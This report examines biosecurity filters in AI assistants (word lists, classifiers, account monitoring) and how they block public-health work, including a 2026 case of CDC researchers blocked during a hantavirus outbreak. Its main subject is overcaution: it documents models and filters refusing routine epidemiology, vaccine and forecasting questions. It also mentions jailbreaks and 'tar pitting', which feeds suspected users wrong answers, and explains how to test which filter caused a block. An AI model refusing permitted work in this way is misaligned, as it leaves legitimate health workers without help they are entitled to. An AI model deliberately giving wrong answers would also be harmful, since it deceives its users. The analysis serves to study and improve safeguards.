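# Keyword bans and other biosecurity filters in AI models, and their cost to public-health users

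## Why AI models block some biology requests, and which health work this touches

Biosecurity filters are safeguards that AI companies use to keep their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. General-purpose assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT have them. The crudest kind is the keyword filter, or blocklist, which blocks or flags any text containing a listed word or phrase. A more elaborate kind is the classifier, a trained model that reads a request, an answer or a whole conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Either kind can block requests from epidemiologists and food inspectors, who routinely write about pathogens, toxins and transmission.

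AI models block some biology requests because the same knowledge can serve both health and weapons, a property called dual use. For example, an epidemiologist studying how a virus spreads reconstructs who infected whom, in what setting and how long after exposure, so that a health department can isolate the right people and vaccinate those likely to be exposed next. Someone who wanted an outbreak to grow would want much the same findings. They would use the same method and most of the same vocabulary, and they would have every reason to hide their purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that the knowledge of pathogens a model needs for vaccine work could also help someone modify a dangerous one.

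### Where a safeguard can sit

The taxonomy sorts safeguards by function and by level. Model-level safeguards change the model. System-level safeguards check or restrict what goes into and comes out of it. Societal safeguards lie outside the product, such as the screening of orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A health worker using an assistant can encounter model-level and system-level safeguards at five points.

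The earliest filtering happens in the training data. Developers can remove documents about weapons before the model learns from them, for example by dropping every document that contains listed terms. The model then has less information to draw on, but users see no refusal. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it is hard to remove dangerous material without damaging useful biological knowledge, and that a model may still piece together a worrying capability from harmless information.

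The next step is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of requests to decline, then reward the answers that human raters, or another AI model applying written principles, prefer. This changes the model's behaviour but doesn't remove its knowledge, so specially crafted prompts, known as jailbreaks, can sometimes bring that knowledge out again. Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while handling harmful ones more safely. However, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations on the model without system-level safeguards, so the result doesn't account for whatever the classifiers in the live product block.

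Those classifiers belong to the third point, where a separate program filters what the user sends and what the model writes back. The Frontier Model Forum groups simple keyword detection with more sophisticated analysis of meaning, and warns that such filters may produce many false positives, "blocking legitimate scientific queries". In July 2025 every member firm's safety framework mentioned this kind of automated monitoring, though only some mentioned classifiers trained for the purpose. A developer using a classifier must also choose the score above which the system acts, and a lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more innocent ones.

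Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over weeks or months, so it can detect patterns that no single request reveals, and its consequences apply to the person. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The case shows that professional training does not by itself make a request safe. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more conservative, over a broader range of dual-use topics, for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher flagged by mistake could then meet stricter refusals on every later question. The taxonomy also lists an experimental idea called tar pitting, in which the system quietly slows down or gives a suspected user useless or wrong answers. For a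 laboratory or health agency, this would be worse than a refusal, because staff would have no reason to look elsewhere.

Finally, developers can control who gets access at all. They may release a model first to verified researchers, check users' identities, or block users in countries under sanctions. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity checks for particular capabilities as experimental or proposed. In 2026 Anthropic's safety policy listed classifier exemptions for trusted users among the protections the company promises to maintain.

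Developers combine these safeguards because each sometimes fails, and they hope the failures will not coincide. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, compared versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. An early version without the system-level classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them, so the classifiers had been making up for the model's own weak refusals. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests even with the classifiers off.

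Stacking layers can also block more legitimate work, though, because a request must pass every layer, and a new layer can't undo a wrongful block by another. More layers also make it harder to tell which one blocked a request, a question that came up in 2026 over the use of Claude at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### What led developers to add the stronger filters

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had released all its earlier models under a baseline standard, ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the classifiers that the new standard added, which monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN information.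 The company aimed them at extended help with the whole course of a weapons project, a much narrower target than any request containing the word "pathogen". It did not intend them to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, but it acknowledged that they might do so incidentally and might occasionally block legitimate queries.

Anthropic based the decision on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards (not to be confused with a classifier's threshold). The relevant threshold was the point where a model could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education to get, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached this level, but the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks the company uses as stand-ins for weapons work. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers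 Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Opus 4 had also outperformed earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and allowed it to apply them early.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis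 of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. A High model needs robust safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, as having High capability in the biological and chemical domain. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High.

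Both companies tightened their filters because they could not rule out a danger, not because they had demonstrated one. The argument for doing so is that the possible loss is very large. OpenAI calls harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company that waited for proof of harm on that scale would act too late. However, the expected benefit of a filter depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the AI model than with other available sources. Researchers still disagree about the size of that uplift, while the filter hinders legitimate users from the day it goes live.

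The precaution has since hardened into standing policy. In 2025 Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the new protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company instead undertakes to maintain or improve them, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the current one in December 2026. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

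- Non-novel weapons: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- Novel weapons: the model can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit in order to develop a new weapon, one that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

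At the second threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong, covering "an expanded set of potential use cases". This threshold may matter more to health users than the first. Helping novices mostly involves established techniques, whereas the help a skilled team would need is much closer to what research virologists ask about every week.

OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have a High biological and chemical rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so the framework requires strong misuse safeguards for both.

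### The health work that uses the same words

Public-health staff could not avoid the suspect vocabulary if they tried. Anthrax still infects livestock, plague persists among rodents in the western United States, and badly preserved food still causes botulism. All three diseases also appear on any list of potential biological weapons. The everyday tasks in which these names and their neighbours turn up include the following:

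- Outbreak investigation: writing a case definition, drafting a questionnaire for patients, working out a likely source and route of transmission.
- Surveillance reports: summarising weekly case counts or wastewater results, or repairing the code that produces them. A spreadsheet column headed "pathogen" is enough to trigger a word list.
- Laboratory diagnostics: choosing a specimen, checking whether a test still detects a new variant, interpreting a sequencing result, updating biosafety procedures.
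- Vaccine work: comparing circulating strains with the strain in a vaccine, reviewing trial data on immune response.
- Food safety: tracing a contaminated batch, assessing the risk of a toxin in a product, wording a recall notice.
- Public information: fact sheets, translations, and answers for a telephone line that worried people call after a suspected exposure.

Some kinds of health work overlap with weapons work more than others. A request for a surveillance summary, a recall notice or a fact sheet usually shares only words with a harmful request, so a safeguard based on what the user is asking for should allow nearly all of them. Diagnostics and vaccine research can share substance as well. For example, information about which changes in a virus let it evade a test or a vaccine has both an obvious protective use and an obvious hostile one. Better analysis of the text can't settle such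 a request, because the text may be the same in both cases. Developers then have to check who is sending the request or accept some errors.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped work Anthropic saw no need to restrict.

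### Words for the errors

People often misunderstand each other in arguments about filters because they use "error rate" to mean different things. Six terms distinguish these quantities. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A legitimate request that the safeguard blocks or flags | A county nurse asks for a measles fact sheet and gets a refusal. |
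| False negative | A harmful request that the safeguard lets through | Someone asks for help with a weapon and gets it. |
| False-positive rate | The share of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks or flags | The filter stops 3 of every 100 legitimate requests, a rate of 3%. |
| Recall | The share of harmful requests that the safeguard catches | The filter stops 9 of 10 harmful requests, a recall of 90%. |
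| Precision | The share of flagged requests that really are harmful | Of 50 flagged requests, 1 is harmful, a precision of 2%. |
| Base rate | The share of all requests that are harmful before any filter acts | One request in 100,000 is harmful, a base rate of 0.001%. |

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, while precision is the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked. A filter can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision.

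All six terms also assume that someone has already sorted requests into legitimate and harmful, but for dual-use work that sorting is disputed. Suppose a virologist at a vaccine institute asks Claude Fable 5 a question that falls under the remaining restriction, and the model declines. Anthropic may count this as the safeguard working as designed. The institute would count it as a false positive, and the definition in the table supports the institute, since the request was legitimate whatever the rule said. A developer's published false-positive rate can therefore look low partly because the developer has classified the hardest legitimate requests as harmful.

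## Filtering by word list: how it works and which errors to expect

A keyword filter's behavior depends on which terms are on its list and how the program counts them. In published research, researchers mostly use word lists to select texts for a slower method to examine, so the lists' errors do limited damage. A list used as the only check on live requests can do more damage, because it can block a large share of health work and still miss many harmful requests.

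### From text to verdict

The developer first has to choose the terms, and can copy them from official documents. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searched biology papers for names from the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research and from the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The search also used added synonyms, some of them much broader than the original entries. For example, the genus names *Morbillivirus* and *Enterovirus* stand in for livestock diseases on the control list, but they also cover measles and polio.

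A language model can also extract the terms. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a model read 15,231 research papers on sensitive topics and list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model confirmed that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms, each with at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers coming from sensitive ones. That cut-off admits terms that are more common in ordinary biology papers than in sensitive ones. A random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "subclinical case", "virological surveillance" and the name of GISAID, the database through which laboratories share virus sequences.

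The program normalises the text before comparing it with the word list, so that trivial differences in typing do not affect the result. Typically it converts everything to lower case, strips accents and extra spaces, and treats hyphenated and unhyphenated spellings as the same. This is especially important for virus names, which scientists write in several ways.

The program then compares the text with the list. It can require an exact word, accept any word with the same stem (so that "infect" also finds "infectious" and "infection"), or require a whole phrase. A program that ignores word boundaries also finds terms inside unrelated words. For example, "pricing" contains "ricin", the name of a plant toxin, so a budget officer's question about vaccine pricing would match. Fuzzy matching also accepts near matches, which helps with misspellings. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity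 Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) uses a similarity score that runs up to 100 and treats 87 or more as a match. The score compares a term with the most similar stretch of the text, so "pricing" would get the full 100 against "ricin".

Some filters require more than one match; O'Brien and colleagues, for example, set the minimum at two listed terms per document. Other filters give each term a weight and add up the weights, so that the name of a rare agent counts for more than "virus". Simple counts are more likely to catch long documents, because a forty-page surveillance report will almost certainly contain two listed terms, while a one-line question often won't. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues instead scored each document by the number of listed names relative to its length.

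Finally, the system acts on the result. It can delete a document from a training set, redact a passage, refuse a request, show a warning, or pass the text to a classifier or a person. The choice of action largely determines how much a bad list affects users.

### Why developers still use word lists

Checking text against a word list takes little computing power. Chen and colleagues tried several methods of finding weapons-related text, from string matching to large language models, and string matching needed the least. The lookups run on ordinary processors, are easy to split across many machines and add almost no delay, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own summary of the study. A live assistant has to check every message before it answers, so the short delay may matter as much as the savings in computing power.

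A list is also easy to inspect. Anyone who has it can look up a term, see why a text matched and argue for a deletion from the list, and the same text always gives the same result. But a developer who publishes the list behind a live filter also shows it to the people the filter should stop. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the list secret, even though blocked users then can't inspect it.

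### Why both errors are built in

Words show the topic of a request, not its purpose, so a list will catch health work along with weapons work and plenty of other text. O'Brien and colleagues print random samples of the documents their filter removed. The samples include a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short. These documents matched the list, and a classifier with a very low threshold then flagged them as well, so a second stage does not necessarily correct the first stage's errors.

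Word lists have removed harmless text from training data before. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the removed pages. The list had eliminated 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Many removed pages about gay and lesbian people were harmless, and only 31% of a sample of all removed pages were largely sexual. The rest included medical and legal text. The paper recommended against using blocklists to build such datasets.

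Word-list filters also miss harmful requests. This error gets less attention than blocking legitimate requests because users don't complain when a filter lets them through. A harmful request may not contain any listed word, since there are many ways to refer to the same thing and a list includes only those its compilers thought of. They can keep adding terms, but each addition is likely to block more legitimate work too.

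Both errors appear in tests of commercial models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Its 61 routine tasks were adapted from published research and were often full of words such as "pathogen", while its 46 fictional tasks hid a hazard and avoided obvious flag terms. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, not the models themselves.

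Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals follow the surface wording of a request. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish that any provider uses a word list, since a poorly trained classifier could produce the same pattern. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also happen if some products were stricter about biology in general. The gap in refusals between the two sets of tasks is better evidence, although the team had designed the hazardous tasks to pass a superficial screen.

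### A worked example

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, 990 legitimate and 10 harmful. A listed word appears in 400 of the legitimate requests, which is plausible for a health agency, and in 6 of the harmful ones. A filter that acts on a single match flags all 406. Its precision is 6 out of 406, or about 1.5%. Its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its false-positive rate is 400 out of 990, or about 40%.

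Flagging requests at random would give a precision of 1%, because 10 of the 1,000 are harmful. The filter's precision of 1.5% is only about one and a half times that. In live traffic, harmful requests are likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred, so precision would be even lower.

The developer could require two listed terms instead of one. Suppose 120 of the legitimate requests and 4 of the harmful ones contain at least two. Alternatively, the developer could exempt phrases such as "foodborne pathogen" or "pathogen surveillance", so that a listed word inside them doesn't count. Suppose this clears 150 legitimate requests and 1 harmful one.

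| Rule | Legitimate requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listed term | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 60% | 40% |
| Two or more listed terms | 120 | 4 | 3.2% | 40% | 12% |
| One listed term, common health phrases exempt | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 50% | 25% |
| Two or more terms and exempt phrases | 70 | 3 | 4.1% | 30% | 7% |

The sizes of these effects depend on the invented numbers, but some of the directions do not. Both changes to the rule can only remove flags, so neither the false-positive rate nor recall can rise. Precision improves only if the new rule drops a larger fraction of the legitimate flags than of the harmful ones, which a developer can't know without a labelled sample of real requests. In this example, the combined rule spares 330 legitimate users but lets through half of the harmful requests that the simple rule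 had caught, and about 96% of its flags are still mistakes.

### Lists that select texts for a closer look

O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of fairly small models from scratch, aiming to keep them from ever learning material relevant to biological weapons so that nobody could recover it by retraining them. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer cannot enforce a filter on other people's copies. The team used a word list to sort about 410 million documents for the main phase of training. Documents with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training set. The remaining 8.42%, or about 35 million documents, were candidates for review by a classifier. In the smaller, more scientific collection for the last phase of training, the share was 9.36%. Because the classifier had to process only these documents, filtering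 added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

The list worked well as a first pass, finding 98% of the sensitive documents in tests on labelled documents. Of the documents it flagged, 58% were sensitive in one test set and 44% in another that included web pages. Part of that drop was inevitable because the extra pages came from documents the list had already flagged. The published counts imply that the list wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the first set, most of which were general biology papers.

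That figure is far above the 8% of web documents that the list flagged, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. Similarly, a developer who measures a live filter's false positives across all users may find a small percentage, even though the epidemiologists among them trigger the filter constantly.

To find out what the classifier contributed, the team also trained a model on data filtered by the list alone, deleting every document that contained two listed terms. They compared it with a model trained on unfiltered data and with one whose data was filtered by the list alone in the main phase and by both the list and the classifier in the last phase.

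| Training data | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, options not shown together | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either test of sensitive biology, so the filtered models had lost most of the relevant knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on sensitive texts. But they could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so this kind of filtering does not replace other safeguards. Adding the classifier cut the share of documents removed in the last phase from 9.36% to 4.96%, with no clear loss of safety. The differences between the two filtered models are small, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that every combination they tried has its strengths.

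The study doesn't measure whether the filtered models know less about the subjects a health agency asks about. The team's separate test of harmless biology covered high-school and college courses but left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlap too much with the sensitive material. The filtered models probably do know less about the subjects that matter to health agencies, since many of the scientific papers that the filter removed dealt with virology or public health.

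O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. This is easier to defend when filtering training data than when filtering live requests, because a model can often learn a removed fact from another document, while a person whose request is blocked gets no answer.

Chen and colleagues instead ran their classifier on every document and removed any that either the classifier or a list of dangerous names flagged. Adding the list did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents. On this evidence, a word list is useful for saving computation, but there is little reason to expect it to catch documents that a good classifier misses.

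Sharma and colleagues also used a word list as a first pass on 52,713 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the biology server bioRxiv. They searched only titles and abstracts and found a listed term in 2,361 preprints (4.5%). The OpenAI model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen more virulent. It flagged 232 that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria. By that measure, over three-quarters of the scored preprints were false positives. One expected error was a match on the word "anthrax" in a historical study.

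The study's scoring flagged research on how a bat coronavirus might spread to other species, which has an obvious public-health purpose, so a flag does not mean that a paper is harmful. The scores also depend heavily on which model gives them. GPT-4.1 gave the preprints an average of 1.16, while a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. Human experts have not checked the results on a large scale.

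Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that string matching inevitably misses papers that discuss the same matter in different words, but they do not count those papers. They scored 500 random preprints that contained no listed term, and the average was 0.02. This is somewhat reassuring, but a low average can include a few high scores. If one in 200 of the roughly 50,000 excluded preprints deserved a flag, the filter would have missed about 250, more than GPT-4.1 found in the 1,000 it read.

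### Lists as the only check

Meng and Zhang tested word lists as the only basis for filtering. They compared a compact list of high-precision terms, a longer list of manually selected biosafety terms, and a comprehensive list that merged their sources. First they applied the lists to CORD-19, a collection of research articles about coronaviruses, and removed every record that matched. Then they used the lists with fuzzy matching to screen 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts.

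| Word list | CORD-19 records removed | Harmful prompts blocked, of 30 | Safe prompts blocked, of 30 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0.46% | 13 | 1 | 93% |
| Human-selected | 20.87% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Comprehensive | 70.40% | 22 | 13 | 63% |

The human-selected list blocked five more harmful prompts than the compact list, but also one more safe prompt. The comprehensive list blocked four more harmful prompts than the human-selected list, but also eleven more safe ones. Meng and Zhang consider the human-selected list the best balance, and these numbers seem to support that view, though the list still missed 12 of the 30 harmful prompts.

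These rates are imprecise because the test used so few prompts. The human-selected list blocked 2 of 30 safe prompts, a false-positive rate of 7% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. Its precision of 90% is high largely because half the test prompts were harmful. At the same error rates, precision would be about 8% for the 1,000 requests in the worked example, where a much smaller share is harmful.

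The CORD-19 results are probably more useful to a health agency than those of the prompt test, because agency staff read and write texts much like these articles. The human-selected list, which blocked only 7% of the safe prompts, removed a fifth of the collection, and the comprehensive list removed seven in ten. To find out how a list would affect its work, an agency should therefore test it on its own documents.

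Meng and Zhang's full design has three further checks: a comparison with a database of pathogen sequences, a detector for long stretches of genetic code, and a measure of similarity in meaning. The system runs all five checks in a fixed order, with the sequence comparison first and the plain keyword match last, and labels each block with the first check the request triggers. Any one check is enough to block a request, so the order affects the stated reason for a block but not which requests get through, although Meng and Zhang argue that it makes the system more robust. If a request triggers both the meaning check and the word list, the system attributes the block to meaning, so counting the labels would underestimate how often the word list matched.

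## Finding out what blocked a request: the CDC and Claude in 2026

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal article "AI Chatbots Know How to Make Deadly Biological Weapons. Some Will Teach You" reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked CDC researchers during a hantavirus outbreak. In one retelling, Claude refused questions that contained the word "pathogen", which would make this a case of keyword filtering, but the retellings give too little detail to confirm that. User reports about Claude models from the same months fit a broad classifier better than a list of banned words.

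### The block during the Hondius outbreak

In April 2026 a Dutch passenger fell ill and died on the cruise ship Hondius, which was sailing from Argentina to Antarctica and islands in the South Atlantic. His wife and a German woman also died. On May 2, tests first identified hantavirus in one of the patients. People usually catch the virus from rodents. Two days later, the World Health Organization (WHO) was calling it an outbreak (Stobbe 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*).

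The WHO led the international response, and the CDC dealt mainly with the roughly two dozen Americans who had been on the ship. About seven of them had left in April, before anyone had identified the virus. The CDC monitored the passengers' health, told Arizona officials that one had already returned to the state, and sent a team to the Canary Islands to meet those still on board. It also worked closely with the states to monitor the outbreak, according to NOTUS's *How the CDC’s Hantavirus Response Became a PR Crisis*.

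Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian news article, reports that the CDC had trouble with Claude when the agency wanted to trace the outbreak. Tracing probably meant finding passengers who had gone home and the people they had met since. That is routine epidemiology, and almost any question about it could contain the word "pathogen".

Accounts of what Claude blocked differ. According to Digi.no, the model refused to answer questions containing the word. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that the restrictions blocked researchers "working with pathogen information", which is a subject rather than a specific word. Digi.no's Norwegian article first appeared in the Danish magazine Ingeniøren, so the story went through two translations, which could have turned a loose description into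 a strict rule.

Even if the Norwegian wording is accurate, it doesn't show that the word was banned. If every question the researchers asked about the outbreak contained "pathogen", every blocked question would contain it too, whatever the cause. Under a ban, Claude would also have refused harmless questions on other subjects that contained the word, but neither account mentions any such refusals.

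The two accounts also omit most of what an investigator would want to know, including the researchers' questions, the name of the model, how long the block lasted, how it affected the CDC's work and how Anthropic answered. Readers therefore can't tell from them how much time the agency lost.

It is also unclear how CDC staff came to be using Claude. The agency belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which cut off its employees' access in early 2026 after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". NOTUS quotes an email telling staff that they could no longer log in "through the HHS enterprise environment". Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that an HHS official had warned them the Friday before. The researchers may have had an exemption, used private accounts, or used another supplier's product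 built on Claude. A supplier can add its own filters, so Anthropic's safeguards are the likely cause of the block, but not the only possible one.

The model was probably not Claude Fable 5, which drew most of the public complaints about biology filters in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), more than a month after the WHO declared the outbreak. Claude Opus 4.7 was available in May, and users were having trouble with its filters too.

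### How to tell a word ban from a classifier

A developer can fix a keyword ban by deleting the term or exempting some phrases, but fixing a classifier requires retraining it or changing its threshold. Users also need to know the cause, because staff who wrongly blame a word may remove it from their questions and get vaguer answers, while leaving in whatever triggered the block.

A word list blocks a request based only on which listed terms it contains. A classifier's score also depends on the rest of the text, although a single word can still change it substantially. An agency can therefore distinguish the two by sending only harmless requests from its own work and changing one thing at a time. It should tell its supplier beforehand, because account monitoring could misclassify a series of near-identical flagged requests as an attempt to probe the safeguards.

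| Check | Result with a word list | Result with a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "pathogen" with "germ" in a harmless question | The filter blocks only the version with the listed word. | Both versions usually get the same result. |
| Use "pathogen" for very different harmless purposes, such as a translation, a recall notice and a vaccine summary | The filter blocks all of them. | Purposes far from laboratory work usually pass. |
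| Ask about the same subject without any listed word | Every request passes. | The filter may still block some. |
| Repeat the same request in new sessions | The result stays the same until someone edits the list. | The result can vary, and can change after retraining. |

If Claude answers even one request that contains "pathogen", there is no simple ban on the word. A list could still require two matches, but the tester can check for that by putting several suspect words into an obviously innocent request, such as a school spelling test. A block that disappears when "germ" replaces "pathogen" is weaker evidence of a keyword ban, because the word may only have pushed a borderline score over a classifier's threshold.

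Testers need to repeat a request many times because a few blocks in a row can look like a fixed rule. A classifier usually gives identical text the same score, but it may also score the answer, which the model words differently each time. If a filter blocks a request 80% of the time, five runs will all end in a block about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a tester who stopped there could easily report a ban that doesn't exist. Twenty runs would all end in a block only about one time in a hundred.

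The runs should cover several days, with the date and platform recorded, because a developer can retune a classifier without changing the model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a user's test of the model on harmless exam questions, warns that its results may not hold after such a change. The test used Opus 4.8 as a control, since sending the same questions to a second model shows whether a block is specific to the first model's safeguards or also happens elsewhere.

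The tester also has to keep everything else the model reads constant. On Fable models, the checks cover all of it, including memory, files, search results and connected data sources, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A block can therefore come from text the user never typed. The tester should start a new conversation with nothing attached, then add the usual files and tools back one at a time.

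Automatic fallback should be off during the test, because otherwise a tester could record an answer from Opus as a pass for Fable. In Claude's apps, a conversation that has switched to a weaker model stays there until the user changes it back. Through the API (the interface that lets other software use the model), later requests in the same conversation can go directly to the fallback model for about an hour.

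The form of a refusal helps identify which component blocked the request. If the model declines in its own words, the cause is probably refusal training. A notice that the chat has paused, or a switch to another model, suggests a separate filter. An unfamiliar error message may come from the agency's network or the supplier's software.

Software that uses the API gets more precise information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that a request declined by a classifier returns as a normal response marked "refusal", usually with a category, which is "bio" for possible biological harm. If another model answered instead, the response names both models. The refusal can arrive partway through an answer or before the model has written anything, in which case the input alone must have triggered it. The category identifies the policy area but not the filtering method.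 Because a word list behind the same interface could return the same "bio" label, the tester still needs the paired requests.

### Hantavirus questions in May 2026

During the outbreak, pell, a user of the forum Hacker News, ran a small test of this kind. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell reported asking Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine and getting only a notice that the model's "safety filters flagged this chat". According to the notice, these filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats", and pell could continue with an older model, Sonnet 4. In a new session, pell asked about the virus itself and got an answer, but a question about developing a vaccine paused the chat again. Another user got the same result with a question that named the Andes virus, a type of hantavirus.

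Both questions were about hantavirus but differed in purpose, so Opus 4.7 was not applying a ban on the word "hantavirus". A keyword list could still have blocked "vaccine", either alone or combined with the name of a virus. Asking how manufacturers update the flu vaccine each year would have helped to check that, but nobody in the discussion reported trying such a question.

A third user had a chat paused on Sonnet 4.6 after asking for a forecast of hantavirus in the United States from 2025 to 2027. That request didn't mention vaccines, so a ban on "vaccine" can't explain both blocks unless the two models had different lists. The request also came after other messages about COVID-19 models, which may have contributed to the block. Forecasting an outbreak is much closer to the CDC's everyday work than designing a vaccine.

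None of the prompts quoted in the discussion contained "pathogen", so the word wasn't necessary for Claude's filters to block a question about hantavirus. The reports show that the block came from a separate filter rather than the model's refusal training, but they don't show whether the word alone would have been enough to cause one. Anthropic told Business Insider that it has "always used classifiers" against requests related to biological weapons (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026).

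If the CDC researchers saw the same notice, they could have continued immediately with a weaker model, and the interruption may have been brief. Someone using Claude through other software might not have had that option, which is one reason the missing detail about the product matters.

### What Fable 5 blocked in June

Fable 5 had much broader biology filters than Opus 4.7. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, classifiers checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models before it reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Through the API, a flagged prompt returned a refusal unless the developer had set up a retry on Opus 4.8.

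The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology questions. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right, because most Claude users don't ask about biology.

The retry mattered a great deal to users whose requests kept triggering the filter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. A laboratory could therefore lose much of the product's usefulness because its software supplier had overlooked a setting.

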